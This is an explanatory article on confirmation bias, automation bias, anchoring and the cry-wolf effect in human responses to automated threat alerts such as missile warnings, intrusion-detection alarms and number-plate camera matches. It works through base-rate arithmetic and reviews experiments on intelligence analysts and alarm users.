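# Confirmation bias in human use of automated threat alerts

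## Alerts, false alarms and confirmation bias

An automated threat alert is a machine's signal that a person, object or event may be dangerous. A human then has to dismiss it, investigate it or act on it. Early-warning radars send such alerts to military command posts, intrusion detection systems to network security staff, and number-plate cameras to patrol cars. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. Psychologists have studied it for decades, often with hypotheses that people came up with themselves. An alert gives people a hypothesis before they have seen any of the evidence, and the question is whether they then look for reasons to agree with it.

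### From the sensor to the decision

Missile warning has the best-documented alert path. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how it worked during the Cold War. A sensor that picked up a launch automatically sent its data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) at Cheyenne Mountain. NORAD's Command Director immediately contacted the sensor sites to find out whether the launch was a valid threat. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's command center opened a conference with NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and the Director had to quickly tell everyone on the line whether North America was in danger.

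On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected an object in space and misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. Officials convened a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle of three levels of alarm, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

Many detectors produce a score or a probability, and the system raises an alert only when that number passes a threshold that somebody chose. Teachers at Chalmers, the Swedish technical university, explain the difficulty with two overlapping curves, one for normal behaviour and one for attacks. Because the curves overlap, any threshold will miss some attacks and flag some harmless behaviour. CUAS Hub's *Real-Time Threat Assessment with Imperfect Sensor Data* summarises a military study in which each location had its own threshold and the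 results were judged by the conflicting aims of catching attacks as they happen and limiting false alarms.

When time is short, commanders may prefer more false alarms to later warnings. From a redacted US Strategic Command instruction, the Nautilus Institute found that the doctrine for warning within a regional theatre allows possible false warnings in order to gain time to alert. A false alarm therefore does not necessarily mean that anything malfunctioned.

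In network security, people depend even more heavily on the machine because nobody could read all the raw data. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers might write a million audit records a day. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms. Some detection systems look for the known signatures of attacks. Others flag behavior that is unusual for a given user, and a person then has to decide whether that behavior is hostile.

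*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes over-reliance on automated tools as a growing problem in fields including policing. A simple case is a camera that reads number plates and compares them with a list of stolen cars. If the software misreads a character or the list is out of date, the officer may see a false match that looks the same as a correct one. The officer can let the car go, check the match by radio, or stop the driver.

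### How often an alert is right

How much to trust an alert depends on four numbers. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are real threats, and the predictive value is the share of alerts that are real threats. Engineers can measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate on test cases, but the person who receives an alert needs the predictive value, which nobody can calculate without the base rate.

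Suppose a system screens 100,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats. It catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Real threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 alerts, 90 are real, which is 8.3%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from the probability of an alert given a threat to the probability of a threat given an alert, yields the same figure:

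predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

= (0.001 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.001 × 0.9) + (0.999 × 0.01)] ≈ 0.083

This detector is fairly good. An alert raises the chance that a case is a threat from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12 (8%), which is enough to justify investigating the case but not to conclude that it is a threat. Detecting all 100 threats would raise the predictive value only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

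Axelsson's network is a harder case, with only two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless events, a third of the alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to find, but it would have to be far higher to make the detector useful.

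The phrase "false-alarm rate" is confusing because people use it for both the share of harmless cases that set off an alert and the share of alerts that are false. In the example above, the first is 1% and the second is 92%. Axelsson switches between the two, using the first in his formula and the second in his remarks on a false alarm rate of 50%. Someone who hears "1% false alarms" and concludes that an alert is 99% likely to be right has committed the base-rate fallacy, which is to ignore how rare the threat was before the alert.

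*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive, because most signals are false, while ignoring them all makes the system useless. It proposes a set of "waiting-time" policies. In most settings, then, somebody has to investigate, and the investigator should start from a probability of about 8.3% that an alert is real and adjust it as evidence comes in.

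### What confirmation bias consists of

In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the experiments, Nickerson (1998) treats the bias as mostly unwitting. People build a one-sided case without noticing, much as a prosecutor would on purpose. Experiments have found that people test hypotheses one-sidedly when they have no personal stake in the answer, so analysts may show the bias even though few of them want an alert to be true.

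Confirmation bias partly affects what people look for. In a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960, people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets and hearing whether each one fitted. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then proposed only successive even numbers. If the real rule was broader, such as any increasing numbers, every answer was "yes" and nothing showed them that their guess was wrong. Nickerson calls this kind of confirmation illusory to some degree. An analyst who investigates an intrusion alert by asking only whether the user logged in at night and copied a lot of files is in a similar position if many innocent colleagues do the same. A useful question is one whose answer would probably differ between an intruder and an employee (statisticians measure the difference with a likelihood ratio).

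Wetherick, an early critic of Wason's task, objected in 1962 that the choice of a test does not reveal the intention behind it. The objection also applies to alerts. An analyst may pull the login records hoping to clear the user, so an observer can't call the search biased without knowing how the analyst would have interpreted either result.

Confirmation bias also affects how people interpret the evidence they find. Nickerson reports work by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which people interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether it bore on a theory they favoured or one they did not. People may discredit contrary evidence or explain it away without ignoring it outright. An operator who believes an alert might decide that a second radar shows nothing because it is badly placed, or that a virus scan came back clean because the intruder was skilled enough to evade it.

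The remaining factor is when the analyst stops searching. Suppose an analyst can check five records on an innocent user, and each record has an independent 20% chance of looking suspicious. An analyst who accepts the alert as soon as one record looks suspicious will wrongly confirm 67% of such false alerts. One who reads all five records is just as likely to find a suspicious one, but can weigh it against the clean ones.

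Confirmation bias can also lead people to doubt an alert. Nickerson notes that a person trying to disprove someone else's hypothesis may also be biased, in favour of believing it is false. An analyst who has closed forty false alarms in one morning may expect the next alert to be false too, and look for an innocent explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that human-factors researchers distinguish misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from disuse, which false alarms often cause.

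### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output although contrary information was available, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. These definitions roughly follow Skitka's in *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with automated aids.

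In one of Skitka's scenarios, the reader is in the cockpit of a twin-engine plane when there is a bang and a smell of smoke. The computer display reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. If the gauges are right, a pilot who shuts down engine 1 makes a commission error. If the computer had shown no message and the pilot had failed to notice the gauge for engine 2, that would have been an omission error.

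Whole institutions can make commission errors. Kahn and colleagues classify the wrongful prosecution of 736 British sub-postmasters for embezzlement as automation bias. The prosecutions relied on a faulty Post Office accounting system. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial contrary evidence, even though this meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Considering the base rate of such crimes among sub-postmasters might have led them to question the figures.

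Published definitions of automation bias and confirmation bias overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which is also part of confirmation bias. The clearest difference is in what the person favours: a source (the machine) in automation bias, and a hypothesis, wherever it came from, in confirmation bias. An analyst who accepts a machine's warning but would have questioned the same warning from a colleague is deferring to the machine. An analyst who would have searched just as keenly for supporting evidence after an anonymous phone call is showing confirmation bias.

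An officer who stops a car on a camera match without looking at the plate shows automation bias alone, because there was no search for confirmation bias to distort. If the officer does check, but asks only about things that would fit a stolen car and dismisses the car's wrong colour, both biases may be present. People are most likely to skip the check when they are busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency about automation occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Omission errors are different because they begin without an alert, so there is no warning to confirm.

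Researchers can measure automation bias on its own by counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then gave way to a wrong machine output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, takes this measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. It does not transfer well to threat alerts because it requires a judgment made before the machine's advice, and usually nobody has looked at the case before the alert.

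Anchoring is staying too close to an initial estimate or label. It does not require special trust in machines, and it can happen after an even-handed search for evidence. For example, an analyst might receive an alert with a risk score of 90 out of 100, find evidence that should lower the score to 20, and lower it only to 60.

### Warnings that produce their own confirmation

A false warning is a warning of a threat that does not exist. A self-validating warning sets off a search or response that produces what looks like confirmation of the warning.

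If the officer in the misread number plate example checks the plate, spots the mistake and drives on, the false alert has no further effect. But if four officers surround the car with their guns drawn, the frightened driver may try to pull away, and the officers' report will list the flight among the grounds for suspicion. Because the alert caused the flight, it is almost no evidence of whether the car was stolen. A search can also create grounds for suspicion without the suspect ever knowing, because investigators who go through enough of anybody's records will find something odd.

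A warning can be self-validating whether it is true or false. For example, an alert may point to a real intruder, but investigators may "confirm" it using only oddities they could have found on any computer in the building. Their conclusion is correct, but the same evidence would have implicated an innocent user equally well.

### Three views of the problem

The first view is that alerts bias the search, because people treat an alert as a hypothesis, then seek support for it and discount contrary signs. The second is that people doubt alerts too much, because experience has taught them that most are false, so they dismiss some that are real. The third is that organisations make warnings self-confirming through the responses they order, the records they keep and the pressure to agree that the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink.

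## The view that an alert steers the analyst's search

Suppose a bank's security software flags a clerk's account for "possible data theft" because somebody used it to copy several hundred files late at night. The analyst on duty has never heard of the clerk and has not opened any records, but already has an explanation for whatever the records contain.

People who think that alerts bias the search believe the bias starts with the label, because it suggests theft and the analyst has to think of other explanations unaided. The clerk may have been finishing the quarterly accounts, or a backup program may have been running under the clerk's login. The label may also make theft seem more likely by bringing it to mind. In *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, Woocher (2008) reviews research in which people judged an event more probable after imagining it in detail. He expects people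 whose job is to look for warning signs to imagine disasters more easily than most.

With theft in mind, the analyst checks whether the clerk plugged in a memory stick, opened other departments' files or visited job sites. These are sensible queries, but asking the IT department when its backups run might settle the matter faster, and nothing in the label suggests doing that. Some of the answers will be ambiguous. If the clerk deleted forty emails last week, he or she could have been hiding something or just tidying an inbox, and the analyst will lean towards the first explanation. After three or four items like that, the case looks solid, so the analyst writes it up and opens the next alert.

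This analyst isn't lazy and needs no special faith in the software. Each step is reasonable by itself, which makes the view hard to dismiss. Theft is the most damaging possibility, so it makes sense to check for it first. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) accept Klayman and Ha's earlier argument that looking for positive instances may be the only way to test a hypothesis that is still vague. But they worry that the same habit can turn into tunnel vision when the hypothesis is well defined. "Data theft" is fairly well defined, so their concern applies here.

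### Heuer on first impressions

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote the best-known account of how early impressions mislead analysts. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he argues that people quickly form a picture of a situation from very little information, and then need much more to give it up.

One of Heuer's main examples is an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter. They projected badly blurred photographs of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, and slowly sharpened them. People who started with a blurrier image needed a clearer picture to recognise it than people who started with a less blurred one. Longer exposure to the blur also made recognition harder. Heuer attributes this to viewers guessing early, growing more confident in the guess, and fitting each new detail into it until the contradiction is too obvious to miss.

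An alert arrives when the evidence is least clear. If Heuer is right, the analyst who receives it is worse placed to judge it than a colleague who first sees the whole file the next morning. Heuer makes a similar comparison between intelligence analysts and policymakers who come to a problem later, though he says it holds only if the experiment's results generalise to analysts.

Another experiment in the book used playing cards, some of them doctored so that the spades were red and the hearts black. People who saw the cards for an instant were slower and less accurate with the doctored ones, even after they learned that the pack contained them. So telling analysts that alerts are sometimes wrong may not be enough to make them notice the evidence that a particular alert is wrong.

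Heuer thinks expectations distort perception more than wishes do, and he doubts that people have any general tendency to wishful thinking. A label can change what analysts expect without changing what they want.

He also blames the way the work is organised. Customers want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, when there is little hard information. Once analysts have put a judgment in writing, they and their organisation have an interest in keeping it. New information then arrives in small pieces, none big enough to overturn the judgment. He quotes an official review of US intelligence performance before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, which found that analysts had often relied on the day's reports, hastily compared with the previous day's, instead of considering the accumulated evidence. Someone who reads a suspect's records one at a time and decides after each whether it changes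 anything could make the same mistake within an hour.

Heuer advises analysts to suspend judgment for as long as they can, which may be harder than it sounds. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) argues that people take a stance from the first piece of evidence while believing that they will patiently evaluate more. An analyst who intends to keep an open mind until all the records are in may already have taken a stance.

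Heuer's book synthesises other people's experiments and does not test analysts. Heuer writes in his preface that he chose the findings that seemed most relevant to intelligence work and interpreted them for his readers, and that he expects some psychologists to complain of oversimplification. The experiments make his account of analysts plausible, but recognising a blurred hydrant takes seconds and involves no reasoning about sources or motives, so the experiments can't establish how strong the effect is on somebody reading login records.

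### Why a consistent item may prove nothing

Heuer's argument about evidence is stronger because it rests on logic. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the available information supports it, and look no further if it does. He adds that they rarely notice that most of the supporting information would fit other answers too.

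Heuer's analogy is a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. He calls evidence diagnostic if it separates one hypothesis from another. To find such evidence, he suggests drawing up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then asking how probable each item would be if each hypothesis were true. Here is such a table for the clerk, with invented figures.

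| What the analyst finds | If the clerk is stealing data | If the clerk is finishing the accounts | If a backup program is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts are among the files | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The copying ran under the clerk's own password | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The activity log is intact | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| The files went to the bank's own archive server | 2% | 20% | 90% |

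Suppose that, given the alert, theft has a 10% chance and the two innocent explanations have 45% each. The customer accounts sound alarming, but they are equally probable under all three explanations, so the chance of theft stays at 10%. The same is true of the password. Collecting fifty more items like these would not help an analyst work out what happened.

The intact log is evidence against theft, even though it is consistent with it. Many thieves never touch the log, so an analyst who asks only whether the log fits the theft hypothesis will count it as support. But an intact log is more probable if the clerk is innocent, so it should lower the probability of theft to about 6%.

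The archive server then lowers the chance of theft to about 0.2%, if the four items are independent under each hypothesis. Three of the four items fit theft, so an analyst who counted them would have thought the case fairly strong.

Heuer therefore tells analysts to pay more attention to inconsistent items than to consistent ones. He says the hypothesis with the fewest items against it is probably the best, whereas anyone can compile a long list of items that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis. This is a rule of thumb, because an item's value as evidence depends on how probable it is under each hypothesis, compared across the row. A message from the clerk offering the files for sale would be consistent with theft, but it would still be excellent evidence because it is quite probable under theft and very improbable otherwise.

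The table shows that counting consistent items is a mistake. We need empirical evidence to know whether analysts make that mistake and whether an early hypothesis makes it worse.

### Experiments on analysts' first hypotheses

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, tested this with US Army intelligence analysts. Working in pairs, the analysts read a battlefield scenario, chose the most likely of three routes for an enemy attack and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of reports and updated their answer after each. Each round contained fifteen items. Three supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. At the end, the analysts rated all forty-five items from −2 (strongly contradicts my route) to +2 (strongly supports it).

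The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had picked at the start. They gave supporting items significantly more weight than contrary ones. They usually recognised contrary items as such, but often treated them as neutral and sometimes as enemy deception.

Some of the rise in confidence may have been legitimate rather than an error, even though the evidence was balanced, because the reports supported two of the routes but not the third. An analyst who began with 50% on the favourite, 30% on the runner-up and 20% on the third, and who rightly ruled out the third, should have ended with 62.5% on the favourite.

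The finding about weights is also harder to interpret because there were three routes. Suppose a report pointing to a particular route has a 60% chance of arriving if the enemy is taking that route and a 20% chance if the enemy is taking either of the others. A report for the route the analyst favours is then three times as probable if the analyst is right as if the analyst is wrong. A report for a particular rival route has a 20% chance of arriving if the analyst is right and, assuming the two rivals are equally likely, a 40% chance if the analyst is wrong. The supporting report is therefore stronger evidence than the opposing one, and even an unbiased analyst would give it more weight. It is also reasonable to suspect deception in a war. The experts still behaved as the bias would predict, but the study may overstate how far they went wrong.

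Cheikes and colleagues tried to replicate it with a design that avoids the problem of unequal weights. Paul Lehner worked on both studies and was first author of the replication's 2008 journal version, so the replication was not fully independent. They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years. Participants were asked to explain the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established its cause. The participants read background material giving three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had produced a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They then read sixty pieces of evidence in four rounds of fifteen, dividing 100 points among the explanations after each round. Half of them also filled in a table like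 Heuer's as they went, a remedy that had mixed results.

The researchers compared how strongly each person believed an explanation after one round with how that person rated the evidence about it in the next. People who believed in the spark rated the evidence for a spark higher than others did, which wouldn't happen if everyone judged each item purely on its merits. Across all three explanations and all the rounds, the correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in strength between items can't explain this correlation, because it compares different people's ratings of the same items.

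The bias affected how strong participants thought the evidence was, but they mostly agreed on which way it pointed. Of 984 ratings of items that the researchers considered informative, only 14 went in the opposite direction to the researchers' own. When participants saw meaning in an irrelevant item, they treated it as supporting evidence 69% of the time if it concerned the explanation they favoured and 61% of the time if it concerned another, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives little support to the story of the deleted emails, in which a suspicious analyst sees guilt in a meaningless item. The participants were more like an analyst who accepts that a clean record counts in the clerk's favour, but only slightly.

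Another null result, which the researchers themselves call weak, concerns whether people stuck to their first choice. The researchers ordered the evidence so that the mechanical accident and the sabotage looked better early on and the friction spark looked best by the end. Neither group's average support for the spark changed by a statistically significant amount after all the evidence was in. Among those who worked without the table, it fell from 30 points to 29, which could suggest stubbornness, but individual scores moved by as much as 40 points in both directions, and the spark's final advantage was small even by the researchers' own ratings.

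Experience seems to have reduced the bias. The correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.23 among current and former intelligence analysts and 0.47 among the other participants, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

The main finding also has weaknesses. The researchers treated the data as 216 observations, but these came from 24 people counted nine times each, and anyone who gave more points to one explanation had to take them from another. The result is therefore less certain than the very small reported p-value suggests. Knowledge of naval guns might also have made the spark seem plausible to a participant from the start and the evidence for it persuasive later, which would produce a correlation without any bias. Participants who worked without the table rated all the evidence at the end, when they might have been justifying their final answers. The researchers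 looked for signs of this among the experienced analysts and found none, but with twelve people they could easily have missed it.

In 2019, Martha Whitesmith published an experiment that used an intelligence scenario. Training people to use Heuer's method reduced neither their confirmation bias nor the influence of the order of the evidence.

To separate bias from honest disagreement, researchers would have to give people identical evidence and assign the first hypothesis at random.

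### Anchors and the order of the evidence

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman assigned the starting point at random in their original anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

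A risk score of 90 on an alert could work in the same way. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the United Nations, so any influence it had was an error, whereas a risk score is supposed to influence the analyst. Finding that analysts worry more about a 90 than a 20 would therefore not be enough to show bias. A researcher would also need to know how much the score should have affected their judgment.

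Woocher expects anchoring to distort estimates of size more than estimates of probability. He suggests that earlier massacres in Rwanda, which killed thousands, may have been a misleading anchor for forecasts before the 1994 genocide, which killed 800,000. If he is right, an alert reading "200 files copied" may cause more distortion in the analyst's estimate of how much the clerk took than in the judgment of whether the clerk took anything.

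Tversky and Kahneman also asked students to estimate a product within five seconds. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Heuer describes a visual counterpart using a series of drawings in which a man gradually changes into a woman. People who started at the man's end kept seeing a man long after a new viewer would have seen a woman, and the reverse happened to people who started at the other end.

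In these cases, what came first had the most influence. If that held for alerts, putting the label above the records on the screen would favour the label. But Cheikes and colleagues point out that much of the research on the order of evidence, including work by Hogarth and Einhorn, found that the latest item counted most. They suspect that the amount of evidence explains the conflict, since Hogarth and Einhorn varied only two critical items. They also cite work by Adelman and colleagues in which either early or late evidence could have more influence, depending on whether the situation allowed people to explain away the late evidence.

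That last finding is worrying for threat analysis, because an analyst can nearly always explain away a reassuring record by supposing that the adversary is hiding something. Tolcott's analysts did this when they called contrary reports deceptive. Early information therefore probably has the advantage in this kind of work. But this is a guess from studies that used only a few items, and none of them varied where a warning appeared on an analyst's screen.

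### From a briefing to a machine's label

The Army analysts chose their own first hypotheses from a scenario, and the Iowa participants got theirs from background reading. Experiments with automated aids are closer to the alert setting because a machine supplies the label. Applying the older results to alerts requires several assumptions about the analyst and the work.

Confirmation bias requires evidence that is open to interpretation. The Iowa material contained conflicting expert testimony on mechanics and psychology, so people could reasonably disagree about how much weight each item deserved. A police officer who compares a number plate with the camera's reading of it has nothing to interpret. The bias should be greatest in long investigations that rely on circumstantial evidence, such as those of suspected insiders.

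To steer the search, the label also has to suggest an explanation. An analyst can work out which records to pull from "possible data theft" but not from "unusual activity, score 71." But a specific label could do more harm than the briefings did, because the Iowa participants had three explanations from the beginning and an analyst with an alert usually has one.

The view is mainly about which records analysts look up and when they stop, but the researchers in both studies handed out the evidence in fixed rounds. Tolcott and colleagues do report that their analysts sought confirming evidence, while Cheikes and colleagues say they tested only how people assess evidence they already have. Participants in the Iowa experiment could not miss evidence by failing to ask for it, because the researchers supplied all of it. The best evidence for the view therefore concerns how people weigh evidence,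 and the claims about one-sided queries and early stopping rest more on Heuer's description of how analysts behave.

Some practitioners doubt that such experiments are much use. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes many bias experiments as unrealistic and defends the intuition of experienced analysts, who often have to act quickly where nobody can know the right answer. It also argues that talk of bias means little without some measure of how far the bias takes people from the truth. The Iowa study is open to that objection because the cause of the explosion is unknown. The researchers could show that participants weighed the evidence differently, but not that any reached the wrong conclusion.

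The alternative to experiments is to look at real failures, but it is easy to read too much into them. Hubal, Staszewski and Marrin (2007) observe in *Overcoming Decision Making Bias* that expert panels investigating intelligence failures sometimes list biased judgment among the causes. Cheikes and colleagues mention a Senate report of this kind and add in a footnote that such anecdotal evidence "may itself be an instance of confirmation bias."

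The most doubtful assumption is that the analyst adopts the alert's label as a hypothesis. Tolcott's analysts had picked a route and put a number on their confidence, so changing their minds meant contradicting themselves, whereas an analyst who closes an alert contradicts only the software. The Iowa participants were also choosing among three credible explanations, but most alerts from a typical detector are false, and analysts learn this quickly. Dstl notes that analysts often compare a system's answer with answers from elsewhere, and trust it less if they can't see how the system reached it.

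An analyst like that may start out expecting another false alarm, and everything Heuer describes could then work against the alert.

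## The view that analysts doubt alerts too much

Suppose the bank's software has flagged sixty accounts this month, and every alert was caused by a backup, someone working late or a new employee opening the wrong folder. When the alert about the clerk arrives, the analyst already has an innocent explanation in mind and closes the alert in twenty seconds. If the clerk was stealing, nobody may notice for months.

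People who think doubting alerts too much is the more common mistake also think critics are too quick to call analysts biased. Ignoring a poor detector can be sensible, and so can starting an investigation by looking for what a thief would have done.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or to stop responding, after too many false ones. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment on this by Getty and colleagues. People mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

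Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 students. Each student worked in the simulated control room of a chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed but varied how common faults were between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding at each mistake, and then saw the system's real figures.

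In the first experiment, the students could not check their alarms. By the second half, those in the 10% group responded to only about 16% of their alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

These 16 acted sensibly given the experiment's rules. Students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a fault or responded to a false alarm. When most alarms are false and nobody can tell which, ignoring them all is the best policy under that scoring.

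Another 16 of the 35 responded to some alarms and ignored others. This lowers a student's score when most alarms are false, even though it looks more careful. If 30% of the alarms are true, a student who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while one who responds to a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). The remaining three students responded to nearly every alarm. So in the groups where most alarms were false, many students made the mistake of responding too often.

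Manzey and colleagues add that ignoring alarms may be rational in this sense and still be unsafe. In a real plant, a missed fault could do far more harm than a needless response.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system: compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is taking no precautions while it is silent. An analyst who has stopped reading alerts has low compliance but may still have high reliance, assuming that every account without an alert is safe.

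According to Meyer, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed threats should mainly reduce reliance. The chemical plant experiments largely fit this. In the first one, every student in the 10%, 30% and 50% groups trusted the system almost completely when it gave no alarm, because at least 86% of the containers it passed were good. The many false alarms did not reduce this trust. Manzey and colleagues note that some other experimenters have found that false alarms reduce reliance as well, so compliance and reliance may not be fully independent.

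People seem to forgive false alarms more easily than misses. In the second experiment, students could check containers themselves. When the system passed a container without an alert, it was right 98% of the time for one group and 93% for another. The first group checked almost none of the passed containers, and the second checked about 40%.

During practice, the students learned of both kinds of mistake from the buzzer, but a bank analyst learns of a false alarm within minutes and rarely learns of a missed theft. Experience at the bank will therefore tend to reduce compliance but not reliance, so the analyst ends up neglecting the flagged accounts without looking any harder at the others.

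Low compliance isn't inevitable, though. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students searched for a visual signal using a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how good the indicator was, but those with a worthless one kept responding to it until the end. It was hardest to ignore when it was part of the display they were already watching.

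### Acting on an alert without believing it

Someone who responds to an alert need not believe it. In the earlier screening example, 90 alerts were real and 999 were false. Responding to all of them makes sense if

90 × cost of a miss > 999 × cost of a needless response,

which means that a miss has to cost more than 11.1 times as much as a needless response. If each needless response uses up £50 of staff time, the bank should respond to every alert as long as the average theft would cost it more than £555. (This assumes that responding prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the figure doubles.)

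An analyst at that bank can correctly believe that an alert is 92% likely to be false and still be right to respond. A researcher who saw the team answer every alert and diagnosed automation bias would be wrong. Closing an alert unread is equally weak evidence that an analyst doubts alerts too much, because the analyst may have judged its chances accurately and decided that the likely loss was too small to justify reading it.

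The two kinds of error may also harm different people. A needless response takes up part of the analyst's afternoon, while a missed theft costs the bank money. Neglecting an alert can then be sensible for the analyst but bad for the bank, even when nobody has misjudged the evidence.

In most offices, analysts have a third option, which is to check the alert before deciding. If a check costs £5 and shows whether the threat is real, checking all 1,089 alerts would cost £5,445 and find 90 threats. This would be worthwhile if the average theft would cost more than about £60. At that price, ignoring alerts is hard to defend unless the analysts have no time to check them.

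### What people do when they can check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave students this third option, a check that took about eight seconds and was always correct. Students could not order supplies during the check.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the groups with 10% and 30% true alarms, only two of the 32 students ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the session. Most students checked nearly every alarm, even when nine in ten proved false. As a result, the 10% group made the most accurate decisions. They were right about 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the 90% group, where many responded without checking.

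Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking, and the scoring supports this. A student in the 10% group would earn an average of 1.6 points per alarm by ignoring them all and at most 2 by checking. Checking therefore gained at most 0.4 points per alarm on average, while eight seconds of ordering supplies was worth about one point at the pace students had managed in the first experiment. Students in the 90% group accepted a one-in-ten risk of a needless response, but those in the 10% group would not accept a one-in-ten risk of a miss, although the penalty was the same.

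People who knew that 90% of the alarms were false still took them seriously when they could check them quickly and conclusively. This is some evidence against the view that people doubt alerts too much. It also suggests that the analyst who closes the clerk's alert in twenty seconds may be less typical, unless something else is stopping that analyst from checking.

### Too many alerts

Workload is one possible explanation for why real threats go unexamined. Suppose a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks and deals with alerts, receives the 1,089 alerts but has time to examine only 300. If it picks them at random, it will examine about 25 of the 90 real threats and leave about 65 unexamined, even if nobody on the team doubts the alerts.

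Manzey and colleagues tested two ways of making checks less attractive. In the third experiment, they lengthened each check from eight seconds to about 14. This changed little, and only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, they went back to the short check but gave everyone an extra task, replacing the coolant in the plant's tanks. The cry-wolf effect returned in the 10% group, which ignored most of its alarms. Three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%.

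In the 70% group, busier students accepted more alarms without checking, which is consistent with automation bias, so a higher workload did not simply make people sceptical. In the 30% group, checking was still the most common response. Students with too much to do seem to have relied on what they knew about the alarms in general, dismissing the worst and trusting the better ones.

If that carries over to security teams, an overloaded team will neglect alerts from its least accurate detectors and accept those from its most accurate ones without checking. The comparison is loose because the participants were students, each session was short and every check was conclusive. A security analyst can spend an hour on login records and still be unsure. The alarms were also more accurate than many that security teams get. The worst were right 10% of the time, while one of Axelsson's hypothetical detectors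 was right only 2% of the time. Less accurate alarms and slower checks would both make neglect more tempting, so the experiments may understate how common it is. They also suggest that a manager who finds unread alerts should look at the team's workload before blaming its attitude.

### Why looking for a match can be efficient

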